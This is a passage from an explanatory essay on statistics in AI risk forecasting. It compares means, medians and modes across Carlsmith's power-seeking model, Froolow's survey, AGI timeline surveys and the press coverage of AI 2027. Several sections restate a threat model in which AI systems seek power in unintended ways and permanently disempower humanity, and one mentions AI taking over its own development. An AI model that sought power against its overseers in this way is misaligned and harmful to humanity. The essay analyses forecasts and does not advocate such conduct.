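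pooled variance = average variance within each person's distribution + variance of the means

For the first panel this is 4 + 100, and for the second 100 + 0. A survey of best estimates alone would show a wide split in the first panel and perfect agreement in the second.

Many researchers also seem to be uncertain as individuals. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought that human-level AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. The profession is therefore not divided between people sure of survival and people sure of extinction, although a panel of sceptics and concerned participants can make it look that way.

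The pooled variance can also be too small, because experts who have read the same papers can share errors, as neural networks trained on the same text do.

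## Chains of uncertain steps

The surveys asked researchers for a single probability of catastrophe. A different approach is to divide the route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this approach to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The model has six steps:

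1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what they could do with power, and outperform the best humans at important tasks such as scientific research or persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
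4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This continues until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth.

Carlsmith gave the first three steps probabilities of 65%, 80% and 40%, which multiply to 21%. The overall estimate was about 5%, so the last three probabilities must multiply to roughly 24%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

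Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps, so their product is exactly the probability that every step happens, even if the steps aren't independent. The probability that A and B both happen is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A. If Carlsmith's conditional probabilities are right, their product is the predictive probability of catastrophe, and it already allows for uncertainty about each step.

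### A toy chain

Problems arise when we put a distribution on each step and combine the distributions. Suppose a chain has six steps, and we think each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the steps are unrelated, all 64 combinations are equally likely.

| Steps with probability 0.9 | Combinations | Probability of catastrophe | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 53% |
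| 5 | 6 | 5.9% | 35% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% | 10% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.073% | 1.5% |
| 0 to 2 | 22 | 0.008% or less | 0.1% |

If an outcome requires six steps, and each step's probability is independently and equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the mean probability of the outcome is 0.5⁶, or 1.56%. The median and the mode are both 0.073%, and only 7 of the 64 combinations exceed the mean. Lowering one step from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the product nine times smaller, and the other steps can't make up for it because no probability can exceed 1.

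The six steps could instead be correlated, so that either all of them have a probability of 0.9 or all have 0.1, with both cases equally likely. This could happen if one underlying fact, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, determined them all. The probability of catastrophe is then either 53% or one in a million, and the mean is about 27%. Each step still has an average probability of 50%, but the mean probability of catastrophe is 17 times as high as when the steps are independent. Switching from the median to the mean in the independent chain makes a 21-fold difference, so the assumption of independence matters almost as much as the choice of summary.

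Correct conditional probabilities would account for correlation between the steps. If the steps are positively correlated, each one that happens is evidence that the risk is high, so the later steps become more likely.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated steps | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Steps that move together | 50% | 82% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 27% |

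For example, the 82% is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, because after the first step happens there is a 90% chance that we are in the bad case. Someone who believed the steps were correlated but still gave each one a 50% chance would get an answer 17 times too low.

### Biases in multi-step estimates

Carlsmith warned that people may treat the steps as less correlated than they are, because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened and to update on them.

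The number of steps can also bias the answer. If people are reluctant to give any step more than 90%, six practically certain steps multiply to 53% and ten to 35%. Carlsmith also pointed out that the product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, even from power-seeking AI before 2070, because some such catastrophes don't require every step. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

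These biases mostly push the estimate down, but a direct forecast isn't necessarily better. Carlsmith argues that using few steps, or none, can hide how many things have to happen before a catastrophe. An appendix to his report restates the argument with fewer steps, and also in terms of things going well instead of badly.

A chain can list the steps towards catastrophe or the steps towards safety, and the choice can affect the estimate. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's model is framed around how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, rather than how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state takes six successes, each with a conditional probability of 90%, the chance of failing is 47%. Reluctance to give any step more than 90% then makes the risk look too high. A large gap between the two versions'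 estimates would suggest that the wording is influencing them.

### The Fermi paradox

The best-known argument for giving each step a probability distribution comes from astronomy. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when our galaxy has so many stars. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply several factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins.

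*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show why single best guesses for these factors are misleading. In the example, nine factors multiply to give the probability that a star has a civilisation. If the best guess for each factor is 0.1, that probability is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it had none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

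If each factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%. The mean number of civilisations is still 100, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But the median is about 9, and about a quarter of the distribution lies below 1.

Sandberg and colleagues then replaced the toy numbers with published estimates. They picked one at random for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The resulting synthetic estimates had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, but 30% of them were below 1, so an empty galaxy is not very surprising.

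This argument still uses an arithmetic mean. If the expected number of civilisations is N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e⁻ᴺ, and Sandberg and colleagues average that chance over the distribution of N. Putting the mean of N into the formula would be the same mistake as using the mean failure rate for 1,000 later uses of an AI system.

### Froolow's survey

Froolow (2022), in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied the same sampling method to Carlsmith's model. Froolow entered the essay in a contest that the philanthropic Future Fund ran to test its views on AI. The fund put the probability of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15%, given that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and said that an estimate as low as 3% would greatly change its plans.

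Froolow, a health economist, surveyed 42 readers of websites that often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, with some changes to match the contest. They had no 2070 deadline, separated accidents from deliberate misuse, and assumed that AGI had been invented.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | All 42 | 14 experts |
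|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AGI with the intended goals is at first much harder to build than AGI without them that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to permanently disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
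| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall probability when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages are geometric means of odds, which don't work with answers of 0% or 100%, so Froolow changed these answers to 1% and 99%. Oddly, this meant an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than an answer of 100%.

Froolow used a computer to generate 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each forecast, it picked one answer at random for each of the six questions and multiplied them. It picked separately for each question, so the answers usually came from several people. The forecasts' geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which the essay presents as its best estimate of the risk. About 51% of the forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

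Two further runs also gave lopsided distributions. One used only the experts' answers, and the other used adjusted estimates from Carlsmith and ten reviewers of the report. But only 35% to 40% of the forecasts in those runs were below 3%, so the claim that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% holds only for the full survey.

### Is the risk 1.6% or 9.7%?

Critics replied that the probability to bet on is the arithmetic mean of the synthetic forecasts, which was 9.7%. One pointed out that the essay's own results rule out 1.6% as the overall probability. In those results, there is a 7.6% chance of a world in which the risk is above 35%, and such worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

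The critics are right about this. In the Fermi case, the product is a number of civilisations, which we still have to convert into the chance of an empty galaxy, whereas in the AI case it is the probability of catastrophe itself. The essay quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's example of a God who flips a coin and creates either ten billion civilisations or none besides ours. The average of five billion is useless for predicting whether we are alone. But if the coin set the risk of catastrophe at either 3% or 33%, the overall chance would be the average, 18%.

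Froolow attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to taking uncertainty seriously. But the two figures were also calculated by taking the geometric mean of odds at different stages. This mean gives extra weight to answers near 0% or 100%. For example, the arithmetic mean of 60% and 99% is 79.5%, but the geometric mean of odds is 92.4%. It raised the step averages, and therefore their product, because most answers about single steps were high. It lowered the average of the synthetic forecasts because most of them were low.

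There is no fall when arithmetic means are used throughout. Froolow later multiplied the arithmetic means of the six steps and got 9.74%, almost the same as the 9.65% from the 5,000 synthetic forecasts. The small difference could come from missing answers or sampling error. Sampling the steps separately shows how widely the forecasts spread, but it can't change their mean.

The synthetic forecasts are skewed, however. Most are well below 9.7%, just as most combinations in the toy chain are below 1.56%. A typical forecast is therefore lower than the mean, but this doesn't show that the mean is too high as a probability of catastrophe.

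The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When a commenter suggested dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, Froolow tried it, and the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. Froolow accepted there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean and said the essay's main point was the shape of the distribution.

### Mixing different people's answers

Another criticism is that picking each step's answer separately ignores whether a respondent is optimistic or pessimistic throughout. In a commenter's example, one person gives each of six steps 10% and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives overall probabilities of one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If we mix their answers at random, the mean falls to 2.6%.

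The survey contains a milder version of this. Only 10 of the 42 respondents gave any answer below 10%, but those 10 gave 19 such answers. If everyone answered every question, separate sampling would put at least one of these low answers into about 38% of the synthetic forecasts, compared with the 24% of real respondents who gave one. Since a single low answer makes the product small, spreading the low answers over more forecasts reduces the mean.

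Froolow also multiplied each respondent's own six answers, which shows how large the effect is.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with answers from different people | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together raises the arithmetic mean by almost 80%. The geometric mean of odds changes less because, for small probabilities, the log-odds nearly equal the logarithm of the product, which is the sum of the logarithms of the steps' probabilities. The average of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are correlated. In the toy chain, making the steps move together raises the arithmetic mean from 1.56% to 27%, but raises the geometric mean of odds only from 0.07% to 0.11%.

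Froolow agreed that correlation was the strongest objection to the method, but argued that an error of this size was tolerable when people's estimates differ by a factor of ten or more. The correlations between answers mostly involved the question of how hard it is to give AGI the intended goals. This is a reasonable defence of the skewed shape, but not of the 9.7%. 17.3% is a better estimate of these respondents' average opinion, for the same reason that Murray and colleagues' cyber model picks one expert for each run.

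Mixing the answers might make sense if the correlation came from a bias, such as a gloomy temperament affecting every answer. But the correlation could also come from a real connection between the steps. For example, if AGI is more powerful than expected, people may be both more eager to use it and less able to stop it.

The survey also supports Carlsmith's warning about multi-step estimates. The geometric mean of odds was 23.2% when people gave an overall probability directly, but 2.3% when Froolow multiplied each person's answers to the six questions. A few very low products probably explain part of this tenfold gap. Some respondents may also have failed to update on the earlier steps, or had in mind catastrophes that don't require all six. The essay calls the answers consistent, but it compares the 23.2% with 18.7%, the product of the group's averages, and this comparison hides inconsistency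 within individuals' answers.

None of these figures is a good estimate of the risk, because the respondents chose to answer a survey about AI catastrophe on websites where many people already worry about it.

### Which world to prepare for

Froolow's better argument is that the mean can be a poor guide to how we should act. In a reply to a commenter, Froolow compared AI risk to a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then mentions that an electrician called Smith did bad work in the area. Any house that Smith wired has a 50% chance of fire each year, and any other house has a 1% chance. The owner of a 1% house needs only ordinary precautions, while the owner of a 50% house should sell it or replace the wiring. Neither should act as if the risk were 10%, and the most useful step is to find out who did the wiring.

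The distribution over possible risk levels can matter even if we never find out which level is correct. Suppose a safety project halves the odds of catastrophe. If the risk is known to be 50%, the project reduces it to 33%, a fall of almost 17 percentage points. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the mean is also 50%, but the project reduces the 1% to about 0.5% and the 99% to about 98%, an average fall of only 0.7 points. So the mean gives the current probability of catastrophe, but we need the distribution to work out how much a project would reduce it.

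Both examples depend on splitting the cases by a fact about the world, such as who wired the house. We could describe the same 10% risk as an even chance that it is 9.9% or 10.1%, or as a 10% chance that it is 99.1% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. We would plan differently under each description, and we can't work out which to use from the 10% alone.

Froolow's survey doesn't identify such a fact. A respondent who answers 50% might think the outcome is random, with even odds, or might be unsure whether the problem is very easy or nearly hopeless. The survey recorded the same number for both. The claim that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3% is therefore about the synthetic forecasts, 51% of which were below 3%. It would be a claim about the world only if each forecast represented a possible state of the world, with the right probability.

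The essay suggests where to look for such a fact. Among the questions that best separated low-risk from high-risk forecasts was whether an AI that already had some power could go on to disempower humanity. Experts and non-experts also disagreed most on this question, at 75.9% for the experts and 57.0% for the whole group. Froolow recommends spending more on research into it, and on separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world. The advice is sound if the research can be done before the plans have to be carried out. Any decision that can't wait, and whose benefit is proportional to the probability of catastrophe, should still be based on the mean.

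## Forecasting when general AI arrives

Carlsmith estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, and any estimate with a deadline depends partly on when advanced AI arrives. The mean works well for the probability of an event, but it rarely works for an arrival date, because general AI might never arrive. Suppose general AI has a 99% chance of arriving in 2040 and a 1% chance of never arriving. The mean wait is infinite because it includes 1% of an infinite wait, even though the distribution of possible dates has no tail.

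A median date exists only if eventual arrival is more likely than not. In this example, the median is 2040. But if someone gives eventual arrival a 40% chance, the chance of arrival by any given year never reaches 50%, so there is no median date. The mode is also awkward here, because "never" is more probable than any particular year, even though a chart of the possible dates would still have a peak.

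Forecasters can instead publish the probability that general AI arrives by a given year, which always exists. They can also give the median arrival date on the assumption that general AI does arrive. That median always exists, but readers can easily miss the assumption.

### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used such a condition. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, when they would agree.

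The median expert gave an 80% probability that general AI will arrive. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. We multiply each of these chances by 80% to get the unconditional probabilities.

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Chance by then, without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
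| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Without the condition, the chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the median moves to about 2057. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" would describe an outcome that is less likely than not on these figures.

The mean depends almost entirely on the remaining 20% of the probability. If we spread each quarter of the conditional probability evenly over its range of years, the conditional mean is about 2054. The overall mean would be 2083 if the remaining 20% had an average date of 2200, and 2243 if that average were 3000. If there is any chance that general AI never arrives, the mean is infinite. The median stays at about 2057 in all these cases.

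The unconditional figures are only approximate, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 50%, 30% and 80% chance respectively of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 25%, 24% and 76%, with a median of 25%. An exact answer requires multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

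The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. Both groups may be underestimating the pace of progress. The median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a value of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. But this is only weak evidence about a date decades away.

### AI 2027

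*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of an early date, is a story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent, or much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, to write it.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 when the team started drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, but 2028 by the time they published it in April 2025. Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, explained that the team kept the story's date at 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would be annoying. Other members of the team had later medians,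 such as Eli Lifland's 2031.

Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one-in-five chance that things would go at least that fast. The most probable single year can come this early when the distribution has a long tail of later dates.

### What the newspapers compared

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030, and several newspapers reported that he had delayed his prediction. According to the AI Futures Project, The Washington Post compared the old modal year with his new medians. The Post, The Guardian, The Independent and the Daily Mirror also compared the old modal year with the output of the group's new model when every parameter is set to its median. All four treated a default date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although it was based on Lifland's parameters.

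To measure the difference this makes, we can count a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does in its graph of past medians.

| Comparison | Earlier date | Later date | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mode with new median | mid-2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Old median with new median | mid-2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |

Mixing the two statistics adds a year to the delay, overstating it by about 40%. Comparing the modes gives an even smaller change. The distribution Kokotajlo published in early 2026 peaked in 2028, only a year later than before, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. His forecast had become later mainly because he put more probability on dates well after the peak.

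The AI Futures Project accepts some responsibility for the confusion, because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

### Three statistics from one model

In its correction, the group distinguishes the modal year, the median arrival date and the *arrival date with median parameters*. It calculates the last by setting every parameter to its median and running the model once, and warns that the result sometimes differs significantly from the median of its simulations.

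The two usually agree when only one parameter is uncertain. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project published a simple model of when AI will automate coding. The model starts from the coding *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and assumes the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, these take about 21 months, which puts full automation around May 2028.

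Suppose that only the present uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and an internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4. An uplift of 4 moves the date eight months earlier, to September 2027, while an uplift of 1.04 moves it almost two years later, to spring 2030. Although the possible dates are lopsided, the median uplift still gives the median date, because a higher uplift always gives an earlier date.

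When several parameters are uncertain, running a model with each one at its median may not give the median arrival date. Suppose there are two independent routes to AGI, each with an exponentially distributed waiting time and a median of 10 years. With both waiting times at their medians, the model gives 10 years. But AGI arrives as soon as either route succeeds, and the median time until the first success is 5 years, so the estimate is too late. When stages have to happen one after another, the estimate is usually too early.

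### Adding up the most likely steps

Suppose AGI requires five stages in sequence, each taking one year on average. The stages are independent, and each one's length has an exponential distribution, so its chance of finishing in the next month is the same however long it has already lasted. The probability density for a single stage's length is highest at zero, because a stage can finish in a given month only if it hasn't finished earlier.

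The total time t has the density t⁴e⁻ᵗ/24, which is highest at 4 years.

| Calculation | Years until AGI | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the five modes | 0 | 0% |
| Sum of the five medians | 3.5 | 27% |
| Mode of the total | 4 | 37% |
| Median of the total | 4.7 | 50% |
| Mean of the total | 5 | 56% |

The chance that all five stages together take less than six months is only about one in 5,800, because every stage would have to be short. Yet adding up the most likely duration of each stage implies that AGI arrives immediately. Adding up the medians is still too optimistic, because a slow stage can add much more time than a fast stage can save. Only the means of the stages add up to the corresponding figure for the total.

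The exponential distribution is an extreme case, because its mode is zero. If each stage instead has a lognormal distribution with a median of one year, and the natural logarithm of its length has a standard deviation of 0.5, the stages' modes add up to 3.9 years, while the most likely total is about 5.2 years.

The mode and median of the total also depend on how correlated the stages are. If a single factor, such as the difficulty of AI research, lengthened or shortened all five exponential stages in the same proportion, the total would have a mode of 0, a median of 3.5 and a mean of 5. Adding the stages' modes or medians would then give the correct mode or median for the total. Real stages are probably somewhere between this case and full independence, so a plan that adds up the most likely durations will usually be too early.

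The same problem affects events as well as durations. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any particular month, so a writer who always picks the most likely next step will never include it. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance that it happens at least once is 63%. With ten such possibilities, we should expect about ten strange events, all of which the writer would leave out.

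Lifland said the team tried to avoid this but probably should have included more surprises. It doesn't explain why the story was set in 2027, though, because that year came from Kokotajlo's overall forecast, not from adding up the story's steps.

### Should a scenario follow the mode?

The case for following the mode is that a story needs one coherent path. The median is later than the mode because many different things could cause delays, but a story can't include a small part of each. To reach the median date, the writers would have to pick a particular delay that they thought unlikely, such as a chip shortage. Similarly, some weather forecasters prefer the mode because it is a state their model can pass through.

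Lifland also argues that a concrete scenario gives other people something definite to disagree with and feels more urgent than an abstract argument. Its detail makes the forecast easier to check, too. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. At that rate, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

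The case against is that readers take the story for a central forecast, especially when its title is a year. The AI Futures Project complained that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the team was confident about 2027. The team had stressed its uncertainty several times in the original text, and in November 2025 it added a note that 2027 was its modal year and its medians were somewhat later. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, many readers will probably think the forecast failed, although Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implied that superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027.

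The story's two endings don't help with this problem. Lifland said the team wrote a second ending partly to avoid seeming more confident than it was. But AI takes over AI research in 2027 in both endings, so they show uncertainty only about what happens afterwards.

Using the mode was a reasonable choice for a story, but the misunderstanding was predictable. A second story set in the 2030s would have shown the uncertainty about the date much better than a note, though it would have been a lot more work. Lifland said that even moving the existing story by a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting.

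### The forecasts during 2026

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved their medians for AGI about 1.5 years earlier. It defines AGI as AI that matches or beats the best human experts at almost any intellectual task.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
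|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April change came mainly from faster growth in METR's time horizons and the performance of new models such as Claude Opus 4.6. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved slightly earlier again. It also clarified that its forecasts now assumed AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so some of the change since then may come from this assumption.

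The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at 50%. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes Lifland as saying his median had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

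For AI that can automate all white-collar work, the team's probabilities of arrival before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some forecasters' medians fall before 2028 and others' fall later. Whether a forecast assumes no slowdown matters here too. If someone gives such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 35%.

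One of their calculations kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. This is a legitimate way to update on evidence, but it relies on a small part of the original distribution. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. When a model assigns such a low probability to what happens, the model itself may be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways it might be.

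A simpler extrapolation gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. Using a full distribution instead of a single run changed the date here by only two months, much less than the disagreement between forecasters.

thezvi considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less likely than not, though not by much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is more sceptical. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This is a good reason to distrust dates that come from extending benchmark trends. It is a weaker objection to the November forecast, which rests mainly on METR's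 study of Anthropic. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

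## What to publish, and how it can be checked

Newspapers got Kokotajlo's dates wrong because they compared the mode of one forecast with the median of another. Publishing more of each distribution would have made that mistake harder. There are several ways to do this, and they let readers answer different questions.

### What a reader can recover

Suppose a company estimates how much damage criminals will do next year with its AI product. Its estimate is a lognormal distribution with a median of $100 million, a mean of $308 million and a mode of $11 million. The natural logarithm of the damage has a standard deviation of 1.5. The distribution includes both uncertainty about the average damage and luck in that year.

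Five readers want different things from this estimate:

- The finance director needs the average cost, $308 million.
- The treasurer wants a reserve that will be enough with 95% probability, which is $1.18 billion.
- A regulator bans products with more than a 10% chance of causing over $1 billion of damage. The chance here is 6.2%.
- An insurer offers to pay for the part of the damage between $500 million and $1 billion. Its expected payout is $47 million.
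- A government wants to know the chance that this product and a competitor's similar one will both cause over $1 billion of damage.

| What the company publishes | Average cost | Reserve | Regulator's limit | Insurer's payout | Two products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Median and 90% interval | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seven quantiles | Minimum only | Yes | Yes | Roughly | No |
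| Density curve | With software | With software | With software | With software | No |
| Exceedance curve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| File of samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | If simulated together |

The 90% interval runs from $8.5 million to $1.18 billion, so its upper end is the treasurer's reserve. But the interval shows only that the chance of exceeding $1 billion is between 5% and 50%, which isn't enough to tell whether the product is legal.

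The seven quantiles are $8.5 million (5%), $36 million (25%), $100 million (50%), $275 million (75%), $684 million (90%), $1.18 billion (95%) and $3.28 billion (99%). The 90% quantile is below $1 billion, so the product is legal. The insurer can work out from these quantiles that its expected payout is between $34 million and $78 million. The finance director can work out that the mean is at least $191 million, but can't put an upper limit on it. In this distribution, the worst 1% of outcomes average $6.3 billion. If they averaged $50 billion, the mean would rise to about $745 million and all seven quantiles would stay the same.

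An *exceedance curve* shows the chance that the damage will exceed each level. Here that chance is 94% for $10 million, 50% for $100 million, 14% for $500 million, 6.2% for $1 billion and 0.1% for $10 billion. The area under the whole curve is the mean, and the area under it between $500 million and $1 billion is the insurer's expected payout. A density curve contains the same information, but readers have to measure areas to extract it, and their attention goes to the peak. The peak is at $11 million on a linear dollar axis and at $100 million on a logarithmic one.

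The government needs a file of samples to work out the chance that the two products each cause more than $1 billion in damage. That chance could be as high as 6.2% if the same events drive the damage from both products, and is 0.4% if the products are independent. A file that lists both products' damage for each run of one simulation shows where the chance lies between these figures. As in any simulation, though, few runs fall in the far tail.

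The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that comes close to an exceedance curve. Four AI models forecast the probability of harm at several levels of severity and over several periods, and the dashboard shows the median forecast for each. On 10 September 2026, the median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

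For 2050, the institute also gives the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and the highest, 7.5%. Because there are only four forecasts, readers can use these and the median to calculate the mean. The median, 6%, is the average of the middle two forecasts, so those add up to 12%. All four then add up to 21%, which makes the mean 5.25%. Human experts gave 2% on a similar question.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether people trust numbers less when told how uncertain they are, as they would be if ranges were published. Across five experiments with 5,780 participants, people noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than figures. The experiments were about facts on topics such as immigration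 and global warming, so they don't show how people would react to a chance of catastrophe that ranges from 0.1% to 25%.

### Scoring a single number

A score for forecasts should reward people for publishing what they actually believe. Squared error does this for the mean and absolute error for the median, for the reasons given earlier. For a quantile, the right score is the *pinball loss*. If a is the published quantile at level q and y is the outcome, the loss is

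q × (y − a) if y is above a

(1 − q) × (a − y) if y is below a

The company's 90% quantile was $684 million. If the damage turns out to be $1 billion, the loss is 0.9 × $316 million, or about $284 million. If it is $100 million, the loss is 0.1 × $584 million, or about $58 million. A simpler check is to count how often outcomes exceed the published 90% quantiles. This should happen about one time in ten.

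The scoring rule has to match the summary forecasters are asked for. If the company's distribution is right, its mean of $308 million has an average absolute error of $337 million, while its median of $100 million has an average absolute error of $267 million. In a contest scored on absolute error, a forecaster who was asked for the mean and honestly gave it would therefore expect to score worse than one who gave the median.

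Statisticians call a summary *elicitable* if there is a scoring rule under which reporting it gives the best score on average. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) explains that if two distributions share the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of them must have that value too. The variance fails this test. A distribution that always gives 0 and one that always gives 10 both have zero variance, but an even mixture of them has a variance of 25.

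The mode passes this test, but *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) left open whether it was elicitable. Heinrich proved in 2014 that no score works for the mode across all continuous distributions with a single peak. The failure could have come from oddly shaped densities, but *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) proved that the result still holds when none of the densities has jumps.

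A rough illustration of the difficulty is a density that is nearly flat between 4 and 8 hours, with a very slight peak. Moving the peak from 4.5 to 7.5 hours hardly changes the probability of any outcome, so it hardly changes the average score of any answer, but it moves the correct answer by 3 hours.

*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) notes, however, that the mode is elicitable when the possible values are discrete, using a score of 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss. Someone could therefore score Kokotajlo's modal-year forecasts, at least if he made many of them. For a continuous quantity, the score must count any forecast within a set tolerance as a hit. The best forecast is then the centre of the most probable window, which may differ from the mode.

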